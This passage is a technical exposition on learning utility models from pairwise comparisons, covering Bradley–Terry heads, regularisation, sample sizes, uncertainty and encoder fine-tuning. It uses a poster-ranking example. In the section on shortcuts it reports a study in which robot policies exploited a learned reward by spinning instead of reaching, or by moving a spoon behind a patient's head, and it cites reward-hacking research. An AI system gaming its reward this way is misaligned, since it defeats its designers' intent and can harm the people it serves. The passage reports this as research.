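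A perfect fit can remain a problem even when the comparisons outnumber the dimensions. For coin-flip labels and vectors in general position, the chance of a perfect fit is nearly 100% at 1,400 comparisons, one half at 1,536 (twice the number of dimensions) and nearly zero at 1,700. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) proves that for Gaussian features this change becomes perfectly sharp in large samples, at a ratio of dimensions to observations that depends on the strength of the real effects. Above that ratio the unpenalised estimate doesn't exist, and *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) explains that this means at least one weight is infinite. Strong preferences make a perfect fit easier, so real choices can still be fitted perfectly at sample sizes where coin flips almost never can.

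### Many comparisons among few outputs

Reusing the same posters creates a different problem, because every difference between two of m posters is a combination of the m − 1 differences between poster 1 and each of the others. Comparing 40 posters in all possible pairs gives 780 comparisons, more than the 768 weights, but they provide information about w in at most 39 directions and none in the remaining 729.

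If the 40 posters fall into groups that nobody compares with each other, the number drops further, by one for each extra group. Comparisons among 20 concert posters and among 20 film posters, with none between the two groups, inform at most 38 directions.

A linear head usually needs only 39 embedding dimensions to give 40 posters any relative utilities. On these posters, it is then equivalent to the classical Bradley–Terry model with a separate utility for each poster, and the embedding matters only when the head scores a new one. Training accuracy above 50% therefore doesn't show that the head has learned anything. If coin flips decided all 780 comparisons, the head would still fit more than half of them. It wouldn't fit them all, because the results would contain many cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), which no utilities can reproduce.

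Spreading 500 comparisons over 1,000 posters covers far more of the embedding than spreading them over 40. Using 40 posters gives more precise measurements along each direction they cover, so it is better if only those 40 posters matter.

### Penalties, fewer dimensions and early stopping

The usual remedy is to add a ridge penalty to the summed loss, the same (μ/2)‖w‖² term as in the letter-spacing calculation. This makes the minimum finite and unique, and keeps w at zero in every direction that the comparisons give no information about. In the other directions, the penalty shrinks w most where the posters differ least. If the embeddings have unit length and a typical cosine similarity of 0.6, the squared length of z is about 0.8. With μ = 1 and 500 comparisons, a direction that accounts for 5% of this squared length adds about 5 to the curvature of the loss, and the fit keeps roughly 5/(5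 + 1), or 83%, of the unpenalised weight. A direction that accounts for 0.1% adds about 0.1, and the fit keeps about 9%.

A ridge penalty is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any data, that each weight comes from a normal distribution with variance 1/μ, which helps in choosing a starting value for μ. Under that assumption, the utility gap between two typical posters has a standard deviation of 0.89/√μ. With μ = 1, a typical preference is about 71 to 29, which is plausible. With μ = 100, it is 52 to 48, which implies that people hardly care. Held-out comparisons can then refine the choice. Some packages take 1/μ as input instead, and those that average the loss over comparisons need μ divided by the number of comparisons.

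One can also reduce the number of dimensions before fitting. Principal component analysis needs no preference labels, so it can use all 1,000 posters, and keeping 30 components leaves 30 weights to fit from 500 comparisons. But it removes low-variance directions completely, whereas ridge only shrinks them. If letter spacing lies mostly in component 200, adding more comparisons will not recover it. A reduced set can still hold most of the useful information, as Movva and colleagues' 32 features did for chatbot answers.

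With early stopping, gradient descent starts from w = 0 and stops when the loss on held-out comparisons no longer falls. Wu and colleagues simulated a problem with 2,000 dimensions and 1,000 observations in which only the first 100 dimensions mattered. Stopping at the right time kept both the loss and the error rate on new data close to the best possible, and both grew once the model began to fit every training label. They also proved that, for a broad class of such problems, any method that fits all the noisy labels needs exponentially many observations to get close to the best error rate, while gradient descent with early stopping needs only polynomially many. Their stopping time depends on the true weights, so practitioners need held-out data to find it.

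Early stopping and ridge give similar answers. Wu and colleagues show that each stopping time has a matching ridge penalty for which the two weight vectors differ in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415, and in direction by at most 45 degrees. For a linear head, ridge is the better default because its result doesn't depend on the step size. Early stopping is more useful for neural heads.

### How many comparisons a linear head needs

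Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error of a linear head under four assumptions:

- True utility is exactly linear in the embedding, u(x) = w\*·φ(x).
- The embedding is known and fixed, with length at most L.
- The true weight vector w\* has length at most B.
- People choose according to the Bradley–Terry model.

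Let Σ be the average of zzᵀ over the n comparisons and d the number of dimensions. When the differences span every direction, the estimate ŵ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√((ŵ − w\*)ᵀ Σ (ŵ − w\*)) ≤ (C/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n), where γ = 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB))

and C is a constant. The left side is the root-mean-square error of the predicted utility gap over the pairs in the data. It falls as √(d/n), so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. Leaving the constants aside, 768 dimensions and 500 comparisons give 1.24, larger than the gap of 1 that separates a 73% preference from indifference. Thirty dimensions give 0.24. To reach 0.24 with all 768 dimensions one would need about 12,800 comparisons.

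The bound's constants make it poor for calculating sample sizes. The factor 1/γ is about 10 when LB = 2 and about 150 when LB = 5. The bound also counts all dimensions equally, although most embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. Wu and colleagues bound the excess loss, which is roughly the square of the error above. Their bound replaces d/n with k/n + √(r/n), where k is any number of leading directions and r is the variance left in the others. If 50 directions hold nearly all the variation, a regularised fit on a 768-dimensional embedding behaves more like a fit on 50 dimensions. This is why fits with fewer comparisons than dimensions often work.

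If the embedding lacks a feature that affects utility, the first assumption fails and the error no longer shrinks to zero. Suppose that good letter spacing adds 2 to a poster's utility, half of all posters have it, and the embedding doesn't encode it. The head can't separate posters that differ only in spacing, and it also misestimates the effects of features that the embedding does contain. Consider pairs in which poster a leads by 1 on its other features. Spacing adds 2 to that lead in a quarter of the pairs, subtracts 2 in another quarter, and makes no difference in the rest, so people pick a 67% of the time instead of 73%. The head therefore learns a gap of 0.71 instead of 1, and more comparisons only make that estimate more precise. Zhu and colleagues fix φ to simplify the theory, but they note that the developers of InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model tuned on human comparisons, could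 also train it at this stage.

The bound also applies only to pairs like those in the data. Picking the highest-scoring output is riskier, because its score may rest on few comparisons and be too high by chance. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which choosing the top score loses at least 0.1 in expected utility, however many comparisons one collects. Choosing the option with the highest pessimistic score, which is the estimate minus a margin for uncertainty, shrinks the loss at a rate of 1/√n.

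### Predicting choices and recovering weights

A head can rank posters well even if its weights are far from the true ones. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) treats accurate prediction and accurate weights as separate goals, for utilities that are linear in a known embedding. If people never make mistakes, predicting their choices with an error rate of ε takes on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε comparisons. With realistic noise, no method can guarantee this efficiently for every possible set of pairs. The proof uses pairs that are almost tied. At a utility gap of 0.01, people pick the better poster 50.25% of the time, and it takes about 160,000 answers to tell that from a coin flip at two standard errors. Predicting the wrong winner in such a pair loses little utility, since the two posters are almost equally good. Ge and colleagues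 also show that learning is efficient again when the pairs are well spread out.

Recovering the weights can fail even without noise. Suppose all the true weights are positive and, in every pair, one poster is higher on every coordinate. People then make the same choices for any positive weights, so those choices can't be used to estimate the weights. Bradley–Terry noise helps because the frequency of each choice depends on the size of the utility gap. The error in the weights then also falls as √(d/n), but only if the smallest eigenvalue of Σ stays above a positive constant. Pretrained embeddings rarely meet this condition. Many of their coordinates are strongly correlated, and with 500 comparisons Σ has at least 268 eigenvalues equal to zero. The individual weights of a preference head are therefore an unreliable measure of feature importance.

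Choosing which pairs to compare removes much of the difficulty. Ge and colleagues give a procedure that works through the embedding one dimension at a time, with each answer roughly halving the range in which a weight can lie. If the answers are error-free, getting within a distance of 0.1 of the true weights takes about 140 comparisons for 30 dimensions and 5,500 for 768. However, the procedure requires outputs with exactly specified embeddings, and it is hard to make a poster that matches a given vector, so in practice one chooses among existing posters.

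### Other kinds of head

If the probes show that only a nonlinear head can extract a feature, a small neural network is the natural next step. With 64 hidden units on 768 inputs, it has about 49,000 weights, or nearly 100 per comparison in a dataset of 500. It therefore needs early stopping or a strong regularization penalty. Averaging several networks trained from different random starts also helps.

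The theory gives only weak guarantees for small samples. Sun, Shen and Ton prove that a neural head on a known embedding converges to the true utilities, up to a constant, if utility is a smooth function of the embedding, extreme probabilities are rare, and training comes close to the best possible fit. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their error bound for n comparisons shrinks as n to the power −(1+α)β/((1+α)β + d), where β measures smoothness, α measures how rare extreme probabilities are, and d is the embedding's dimension. With β = 2 and α = 0, halving the bound takes 64 times as many comparisons in 10 dimensions and 2³⁸⁵ times as many in 768. Neural heads do work on embeddings of this size, so real utilities must be much simpler than the theorem's worst case, perhaps because they are nearly linear or depend on only a few directions in the embedding.

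A simpler way to train a head is to label every output "won" or "lost", ignoring its opponent, then train an ordinary classifier on single embeddings and use its log-odds as utility. This allows methods such as boosted decision trees, which don't fit easily into a Siamese design. In more than 12,000 runs on chatbot answers by the same authors, the classifiers usually matched or beat Bradley–Terry networks, but the networks did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. These runs used 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons judged by another model, so they are weak evidence for how the methods would compare on 500 human choices. The classifier approach also discards useful information when pairs are not random, because losing to an excellent poster counts the same as losing to a poor one.

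A Gaussian process places a probability distribution on utility functions. Before seeing data, it assumes that posters with similar embeddings have similar utilities. A kernel function defines how fast this similarity fades with distance. A linear kernel reproduces the ridge head, and other kernels give smooth nonlinear functions. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, use this model to learn what a decision-maker wants from comparisons of experimental outcomes, such as simulated vehicle designs. They replace the logistic function with the normal distribution's cumulative curve and approximate the resulting posterior with another Gaussian process. Their inputs are short lists of measured outcomes, whereas a poster embedding has 768 dimensions. With that many dimensions, most posters are about equally far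 apart and a distance-based kernel assigns most pairs nearly the same similarity, so it is better to reduce the dimensions first.

The computing time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of comparisons. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) report in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* that a Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons on a ten-dimensional test problem. That probably reflects their implementation, since the covariance matrix for 1,300 outputs, two per comparison, takes only about 14 MB. With a few hundred comparisons, computing time and memory are no reason to avoid a Gaussian process.

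A head can also take both embeddings at once and predict the choice without assigning utilities. Using the logit f(φ(a), φ(b)) − f(φ(b), φ(a)), where f is any network, makes the prediction independent of the order of the two inputs. Such a head can represent circular preferences, which no utility function can. It can also represent a taste that depends on the alternative, such as liking bright posters only when the other one is dark. But it gives no score to sort by, so comparing every pair of 1,000 posters takes 499,500 predictions, which may be inconsistent. It is best used to check whether a utility head is adequate. If it predicts new comparisons clearly better than a utility head on the same embedding, a single utility number per poster is too simple to describe these choices.

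### Uncertainty over a linear head

A fitted head gives one number for each utility gap, but with 500 comparisons many different heads fit almost equally well. The Laplace approximation describes them with a normal distribution centred on the fitted weights, whose covariance is the inverse of the matrix

H = μI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ

where the sum runs over the comparisons and pᵢ is the predicted probability for comparison i. H is the curvature of the penalised loss. Directions with many informative comparisons have high curvature and low uncertainty. The utility gap for a new pair with difference z then has mean ŵ·z and standard deviation √(zᵀH⁻¹z). Any other quantity that is linear in the weights has a normal distribution too, a property that *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses to compute how likely an error in the head is to reverse a training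 signal. For a predicted gap of 1, a standard deviation of 0.3 gives a 95% range of 60% to 83% for the probability of choosing a. A standard deviation of 1 gives 28% to 95%.

This takes little computation with stored embeddings, because every zᵢ is already available and H is only 768 by 768. H takes up about 5 MB, and a laptop inverts it in a fraction of a second. The same matrix for an encoder with 86 million weights would have more than 7 × 10¹⁵ entries. Training the encoder would also change every embedding, so each update would require recomputing all the differences. Brown and colleagues saved computation in the same way when they sampled many linear heads for Atari games.

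A new comparison adds a single term to H, and the Sherman–Morrison formula updates the inverse without starting again:

H⁻¹ → H⁻¹ − q(H⁻¹z)(H⁻¹z)ᵀ / (1 + q zᵀH⁻¹z), with q = p(1 − p)

*LLM-Assisted Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses this formula to calculate, before anyone answers a comparison, how much the answer would reduce uncertainty. The update is approximate because refitting w also changes the pᵢ of earlier comparisons. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating uncertainty in utility models, avoids this problem by leaving the factors pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) out of H.

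Uncertainty should refer to differences in utility rather than single utilities. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two outputs with embeddings (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the first weight because their first coordinates are equal, so with a small penalty each output's own utility is extremely uncertain. The difference between their utilities depends only on the second weight, and the data can determine it well.

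Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about the pair whose gap has the largest standard deviation. Cercola and colleagues used a related rule, which also favours strong candidates, on chatbot answers judged by another model. With 1,400 comparisons, the rule's best setting reached 59.7% accuracy on new pairs, against 56.1% for random selection, averaged over three runs. With 3,500 comparisons, accuracy was 63.5% against 54.9%, but this was a single run and random selection did worse than it had with less data, so noise probably explains part of the difference. Cercola and colleagues also trained the last two layers of the language model, so the gain may differ for a fully frozen encoder.

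*RewardUQ* compared a Bayesian linear head with ensembles of neural heads, ensembles of low-rank adapters, and a method that randomly switches off parts of a fine-tuned model. It used a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident errors. The linear head scored best in most settings, though not on one of the three training sets. Its results depended heavily on the encoder. On embeddings from a general language model, the linear head and the neural-head ensembles both did worse than the methods that changed the model's weights. Both did much better on embeddings from a model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. All three training sets had more than 60,000 comparisons, so these results don't show how reliable the estimates would be with 500.

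The formula for H also assumes independent answers from people who share one utility function. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists differences between annotators, adaptive choice of pairs and a wrong model as the main obstacles to valid confidence intervals. If ten people made 50 comparisons each, resampling whole people and refitting the head gives a more reliable range than H does, and stored embeddings make a thousand refits practical. Neither method detects a feature missing from the embedding. If two posters have the same embedding, z is zero, so both methods give the gap a standard deviation of zero, even if everyone prefers the same poster.

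## Training the encoder on the comparisons

Training the encoder on the comparisons can separate posters that a frozen encoder fails to distinguish. It also increases the risk of overfitting, and the encoder may discard features that the choices don't depend on, because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't penalize this.

### One training step

For each comparison, a Siamese network computes the utility gap Δ = u(winner) − u(loser) and the loss −log σ(Δ). Training then moves every weight in the encoder and head a small step against the gradient of that loss.

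The gradient follows from the chain rule. The derivative of −log σ(Δ) with respect to Δ is −(1 − σ(Δ)), which equals −σ(−Δ). The derivative of Δ with respect to the weights is the difference between the gradients of the two utilities. Multiplying them gives

∇loss = −σ(−Δ) · (∇u(winner) − ∇u(loser))

A step against this gradient increases Δ, the winner's utility minus the loser's. The factor σ(−Δ) is the model's probability for the option the person rejected. It is 0.5 when Δ is 0, about 0.05 when Δ is 3, and about 0.95 when Δ is −3. It never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing Δ even when it is already positive.

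### What the step changes in a linear encoder

Suppose the encoder is linear, φ(x) = Mx, where x lists the poster's pixel values and M is a matrix. With a linear head w, the utility is u(x) = w·Mx, and its gradient with respect to M is the matrix wxᵀ. Let d be the winner's pixels minus the loser's. With learning rate η, one step then changes M by

η σ(−Δ) w dᵀ

Every column of this matrix is a multiple of w, so the matrix has rank one and the step moves every poster's embedding along w. A batch of comparisons also gives a rank-one update, because w is the same for all of them.

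In the earlier example, the head gives contrast a weight of 2 and clutter a weight of −1, and poster a leads poster b by 1. Suppose x contains only a poster's contrast and clutter, M starts as the identity matrix, and the person picks a. With η = 1, one update moves a's embedding from (0.8, 0.3) to (0.865, 0.268) and b's from (0.5, 0.7) to (0.430, 0.735). If the head stays fixed, a's lead grows from 1 to 1.34. Both embeddings move along the line of (2, −1), so contrast + 2 × clutter stays the same for each poster.

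By the same formula, joint training can learn a feature that the embedding lacks. If a and b differ only in letter spacing and the encoder ignores spacing, then Md = 0 and Δ = 0. The head's gradient, −½Md, is zero, so the model learns nothing from this comparison if the encoder is frozen. The encoder's gradient is −½wdᵀ, which isn't zero, so the first step of joint training starts to separate the two posters. But this step adds spacing to the embedding along w, mixed with everything else that raises utility. This can make it hard to isolate spacing for a later user who has the opposite taste in spacing but otherwise agrees.

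Deep encoders don't have such simple updates, but with a linear head the loss still depends on the embedding only through the number w·φ(x). An encoder that preserves only this number therefore has the same loss as one that also preserves every other feature. Training a linear encoder with a fixed head changes the embedding only along w. In practice, w changes direction during training, so the updates change other directions too. In a deep network, each weight also contributes to many features, so an update can alter features that don't affect the loss.

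Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, can also erase features that the loss doesn't rebuild. At a learning rate of 10⁻³ and a decay of 0.1, a weight with no gradient keeps 37% of its size after 10,000 steps. The effect is negligible at typical fine-tuning settings. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) trains a CLIP encoder on comparisons of generated images for 4,000 steps, with a learning rate of 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ and a decay of 0.35. At those settings, a weight with no gradient loses less than 0.5% of its size.

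Features can also become harder to read when training leaves them unchanged but enlarges another component. Suppose the component along w accounts for half of an embedding's squared length, and training makes it ten times larger. Scaling the embedding back to length 1 then makes every other component about seven times smaller than it was before training. By the earlier estimate for a head with a ridge penalty, learning a preference that depends on those components takes about 50 times as many comparisons.

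This matters only when a new client has different tastes, or when the poster designs start to vary in ways the original comparisons didn't cover. Keeping a copy of the original encoder lets you start again for a new client, but it doesn't help the trained model with new designs.

A comparison tends to change the encoder less when its two items have similar embeddings, as Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *When Distance Distracts*. For a linear head, the length of the gradient is exactly σ(−Δ) times the distance between the two embeddings. Unit-length embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.999 are one-twentieth as far apart as those with a similarity of 0.6, so they move the head one-twentieth as much when the model is equally wrong about both pairs. Xie and colleagues derive a similar limit for the encoder by assuming that outputs with similar embeddings also respond similarly to changes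 in the weights. The letter-spacing example violates that assumption, but in the language models they measured, gradients grew with distance among pairs with the same error.

Their remedy divides each pair's loss by its embedding distance, relative to a running average. It raised scores by more than 5% on a reasoning test where many answer pairs differ by one decisive mistake. They trained on 80,000 pairs. With only 300, the rescaling could do harm, because it also gives more weight to near-ties, where people's choices are mostly noise.

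### Memorised posters

An encoder trained on only a few hundred comparisons can memorise the training posters by incidental details, such as a particular face. Its loss on held-out comparisons often rises above 0.69, the loss from giving both options equal probability.

Disagreement between people makes overfitting worse. When the model favours one poster by a utility gap of 3, an answer that contradicts it produces a gradient about 20 times as large as one that agrees. Suppose that 73% of people prefer the more legible poster and 27% prefer the other. If the model can use only legibility, the gradients balance at a gap of 1, which correctly predicts the 73%. An encoder with millions of weights can instead find details that identify the pairs where the less legible poster won, and fit both groups of answers almost perfectly.

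A large dataset doesn't always prevent overfitting. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained an encoder and head on comparisons of generated images. They had collected 136,892 comparisons, but the model converged quickly and then overfit. Part of the reason may be that people ranked four to nine images for each prompt. Ranking nine images gives 36 comparisons, but each image appears in eight of them, so the number of comparisons overstates how many different images the encoder sees.

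### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the winners in the data but isn't what people care about. Suppose people prefer legible posters, which also tend to be brighter. In 300 comparisons, the more legible poster wins 285 times and the brighter one wins 240 times. Brightness affects every pixel and legibility affects only a few, so suppose the two posters in each pair differ by 1 in brightness and by 0.1 in legibility.

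At the start all utilities are about equal, so every comparison is weighted by the same factor of ½, and the first update is proportional to the average difference between winner and loser. That average is (240 − 60)/300 × 1 = 0.6 for brightness and (285 − 15)/300 × 0.1 = 0.09 for legibility, so the encoder's response to brightness grows 6.7 times as fast as its response to legibility. Because brightness also varies ten times as much, it contributes 67 times as much as legibility to the utility gaps. At this stage the model ranks posters by brightness and predicts about 80% of choices.

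The 60 comparisons that the darker poster won now have the largest gradients. The encoder can lower the training loss on them either by learning legibility or by memorising the pairs. If it memorises them, it still predicts about 80% of held-out comparisons correctly, because those contain the same link between brightness and legibility. But when someone uses it to sort a thousand new designs, bright, illegible posters appear at the top.

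Something similar may have happened to the model of *Human Preference Score v2* (HPSv2). Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Follow-Your-Preference++*, had GPT-4 rate 1,000 image pairs from its training data. Winners scored 1.4 points higher than losers for brightness, 3.6 for composition and 4.1 for colour. In the training data of a rival model, PickScore, the differences were close to zero. Yuan and colleagues then used each model to choose training examples for BrushNet, an image generator that fills in missing regions. The version trained on HPSv2's choices scored 79.2 for brightness, against 73.5 with PickScore, and its images looked too bright and unnaturally vivid. With another generator, whose original images were plainer, the gap was only 0.5 points and the results were pleasing. We can't tell from the ratings whether people valued brightness itself or something that came with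 it.

A utility model can predict held-out comparisons accurately and still lead to bad behaviour when a robot is trained to maximise it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained utility models for simulated robots on 52,326 comparisons generated from a known true reward. For an arm that had to reach a target, the model predicted 96.6% of held-out comparisons correctly. A robot trained to maximise the learned utility folded its arm and spun, reaching the target in only 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for a robot trained on the true reward. In a feeding task, almost all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, and therefore rated moving the spoon behind the patient's head above feeding the patient.

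These models took measurements such as joint angles as input, not images. Removing measurements that had no effect on the true reward greatly improved the reaching robot's performance. A frozen encoder can help in a similar way, because the head can only use shortcuts that rely on information preserved in pretraining. Pretraining may have discarded compression artefacts, for instance, which an encoder trained on the comparisons could learn to detect. But many frozen embeddings preserve information about brightness, which the head can still use as a shortcut.

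*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) looks for shortcuts during training on text. It alters answers without changing their meaning, and records how much the utility gap changes and whether the predicted winner flips. Strongly affected comparisons then get less weight in the Bradley–Terry loss. For posters, one could darken the brighter poster in each pair and check whether the prediction flips. Reducing the weight of many comparisons loses a lot of information when there are only 300. One could instead add the darkened copies to the training data with people's original choices, but this is right only if brightness doesn't affect which poster people prefer.

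### Feature distortion and fitting the head first

A newly added head usually starts with random or zero weights. A linear encoder's updates follow the head's direction, so its first updates adapt the embedding to a head that has not yet been trained on the task. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) observe in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that these updates change how the encoder responds to features that vary in the training data, but not how it responds to other features. The head then fits the altered features and predicts poorly from the unaltered ones.

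Suppose, for example, that the pretrained encoder computes one number, contrast + spacing, and the true utility is twice that number. The posters in every training pair differ in contrast but have the same spacing. If the encoder stays frozen, then with many comparisons the head learns a weight of 2, which is also correct for spacing.

Now we train both parts together, starting the head's weight at 0. With very small steps, the square of the head's weight minus the square of the encoder's coefficient on contrast stays constant, here at 0 − 1 = −1. Training settles when the product of the two is 2, which happens at a head weight of 1.25 and a coefficient of 1.60. The model then values contrast correctly, but the encoder's coefficient on spacing is still 1, so the model gives spacing a value of 1.25 instead of 2.

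Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks with squared loss. When the pretrained features are good, fine-tuning has a larger error than a frozen encoder on data unlike the training data, throughout training. To fix this, they fit the head on the frozen encoder first and then train both. In the example, the head then starts at 2, where the loss is already at its minimum, so further training changes neither the head nor the encoder.

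They tested this on image classification, with training sets from 20,000 to over a million images. They measured accuracy on new images like the training images and on ten shifted test sets, such as photographs after training on sketches:

| Method | Similar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning from a random head | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Frozen encoder, linear head | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

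Early stopping didn't explain the difference. Even with the stopping point and learning rate chosen on the shifted images themselves, fine-tuning reached 61.3% and the frozen encoder 67.1%. The frozen encoder scored lower than fine-tuning on the two test sets that most resembled the training data, in one case 82.7% against 92.3%.

The measured movement of the features only partly supports the theory. On an animal dataset, fine-tuning moved the embeddings of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. Familiar images moved more, as predicted, but in the linear theory, features absent from the training data don't move at all. Fitting the head first had a much clearer effect, cutting both movements to about 0.001.

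Later work mostly confirmed the benefit. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) attributes the embedding's smaller movement to two effects of fitting the head first. The predictions are already more accurate, so the gradients are smaller. The head's weights are also larger, so the embedding can move less and still produce the same change in the output. The larger weights can make the predicted probabilities too extreme, but dividing all utilities by a constant chosen on held-out data can correct this.

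*A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) studied a shared model that each client adapts to its own data, as one might adapt a general utility model to one person. Fitting the head first consistently beat the other methods tested and reduced distortion. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (2023) points out that a model can avoid distortion and still rely on the simplest feature available, as in the brightness example. It combines the two-stage method with techniques to counter this reliance, such as averaging several classifiers that use different features.

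*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) adds a more serious qualification. It studies a small nonlinear network that already has all but one of the features it needs. In the experiment, the network had 20 features, 500 inputs and 4,000 training examples. Fitting the head first worked well early in training, but the distortion eventually became about as large as with ordinary fine-tuning. A head fitted without the missing feature compensates by giving the other features the wrong weights. When the network starts to learn the missing feature, those weights have to change, and the old features change with them.

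Two other methods preserved the old features while learning the new one. One lets the head learn much faster than the encoder throughout training, so that the readjustment happens in the head. The other penalises the distance of the encoder's weights from their pretrained values. Both took substantially more passes through the data. For the first method, Boursier and Flammarion prove that the number of examples needed grows with the number of inputs and doesn't depend on how many features the network already has. Learning everything from scratch needs a number of examples at least on the order of the number of inputs times the number of features.

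Those results came from examples with exact numerical labels, and comparisons carry much less information. Still, they suggest that fitting the head first is enough when the embedding already contains the relevant features and needs only small corrections. If the embedding lacks a relevant feature, such as letter spacing, the head should also keep a much higher learning rate than the encoder during the second stage, and training should stop based on performance on held-out comparisons.

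### Which weights to train, and how fast

Training an encoder from random weights on a few hundred comparisons is realistic only when the inputs are short lists of numbers, such as a robot's joint angles and speeds. For images, pretrained weights are the only sensible starting point, because a network can't learn useful visual features from 300 comparisons.

Published learning rates for pretrained encoders are low. Xu and colleagues used 10⁻⁵. *Human Preference Score v2* raised its rate gradually over the first 500 steps and then lowered it. It trained for 4,000 steps of 128 comparisons each, 512,000 in total. That is roughly the size of its dataset, so it used most comparisons about once.

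These recipes don't carry over to small sets. One pass through 300 comparisons in batches of 64 takes five steps. The usual optimiser, Adam, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, so five steps at 10⁻⁵ change a weight by about 0.00005, which has almost no effect. A small set needs many passes or a higher rate, and either makes it easier for the encoder to memorise the comparisons. It is therefore better to choose the number of passes using held-out comparisons than to copy it from a large project.

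Training only part of the encoder is the most common safeguard. *Human Preference Score v2* trains the last 20 layers of CLIP's image encoder and the last 11 of its text encoder. Xu and colleagues tried freezing different shares of the layers and got the best accuracy by freezing 70%. Early layers encode colours and simple patterns that most tasks need, so there is usually less reason to change them. But if an early layer discards information about letter spacing, training the later layers can't recover it.

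Freezing the early layers also saves computation, because one can run them once per poster and store the output. That output is larger than a single embedding. With 576 patches per poster and 1,024 numbers per patch, the stored output for 1,000 posters takes up about 2.4 GB.

The layers worth freezing aren't always the early ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a model that scores answers about images. Meta trained the image encoder and the layers connecting it to the language model, but froze the language model's self-attention layers, which came from an earlier utility model for text. Freezing them generally improved accuracy, especially where judging an answer required knowledge or a sense of good writing. *Fine-Tuning without Distortion*, a talk on the work by Kumar and colleagues, also recommends tuning selected parts to preserve what the model learned in pretraining.

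Low-rank adapters leave every original weight in place. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), which uses one in a utility model for text, gives the standard formula:

W′ = W + BA

Here W is a frozen d × d matrix, B is d × r, A is r × d, and r is much smaller than d. Training changes only A and B. For d = 768 and r = 8, they contain 12,288 numbers, 2% of the 589,824 in W. Adapting four such matrices in each of 12 layers gives about 590,000 trainable weights. With 300 comparisons, that is still nearly 2,000 weights per comparison. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), which builds its utility model from an image generator, uses a rank of 64, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and one pass through its data.

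Removing an adapter restores the original encoder exactly, so one can store a separate adapter for each client. But a low rank doesn't prevent shortcuts. In the linear example, learning to rank posters by brightness was a rank-one change, which even the smallest adapter can make.

### Adapting a vision-language embedding with selected comparisons

Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, train small networks on top of a frozen encoder and ask for comparisons only where they are most useful. Their method, ROVED, teaches simulated robot arms tasks such as opening a drawer. The encoder embeds camera images and task descriptions in the same space, so the similarity between an image and "open the drawer" gives a rough score for each moment. ROVED adds up the scores within each short recording to judge which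 of two recordings is better.

These rough judgements train a separate utility model, which in turn helps to find the unreliable ones:

1. If the utility model roughly agrees with a judgement, ROVED keeps it.
2. If the two disagree very strongly, ROVED reverses the judgement.
3. If the case is in between, ROVED may send it to an oracle, meaning a person or a large vision-language model that gives more reliable answers.

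The Bradley–Terry loss on the oracle's answers also trains two small networks, one on top of the image embedding and one on top of the text embedding. A second loss trains the adapted image embeddings to predict which action led from one image to the next, which helps them retain information about movement.

In most of the eight tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE, an established method that relies on the oracle alone, with half as many oracle comparisons. In three harder tasks, it needed 63.5% to 80% fewer. Reusing networks adapted to one task for a related task reduced the number of comparisons needed by at least 75%, and in the best case 2,500 comparisons were as effective as 25,000.

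Ghosh and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Without any adaptation of the embedding, the robot's success rate rose at first and then fell. The same happened when the small networks learned from comparisons alone, without the action-prediction loss. They explain that the early comparisons come from a clumsy robot, and the embedding generalises poorly to the movements of a better one. This fits the argument that the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't preserve features that become important later, although they measured success rates and not the contents of the embedding. Choosing comparisons at random also did worse than the full method.

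ROVED keeps its large encoder frozen, so it is closer to training a deeper preference head than to full joint training. Its savings also come partly from the free judgements and the selection of comparisons. It uses thousands of answers, so its results are weak evidence of what 300 would achieve.

### A contrastive alternative to the Bradley–Terry loss

Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, train an encoder on comparisons without predicting the winner of each pair. Their method, SARA, puts all the winning recordings of robot behaviour in one set and all the losing ones in another. In every pass through the data, it randomly splits each set into two halves. One network encodes each recording, and a second turns each half into a single vector. The contrastive loss from SimCLR pulls the two winning vectors together, pulls the two losing vectors together, and pushes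 winners and losers apart. The utility of new behaviour is the cosine similarity between its vector and the vector for all the winners.

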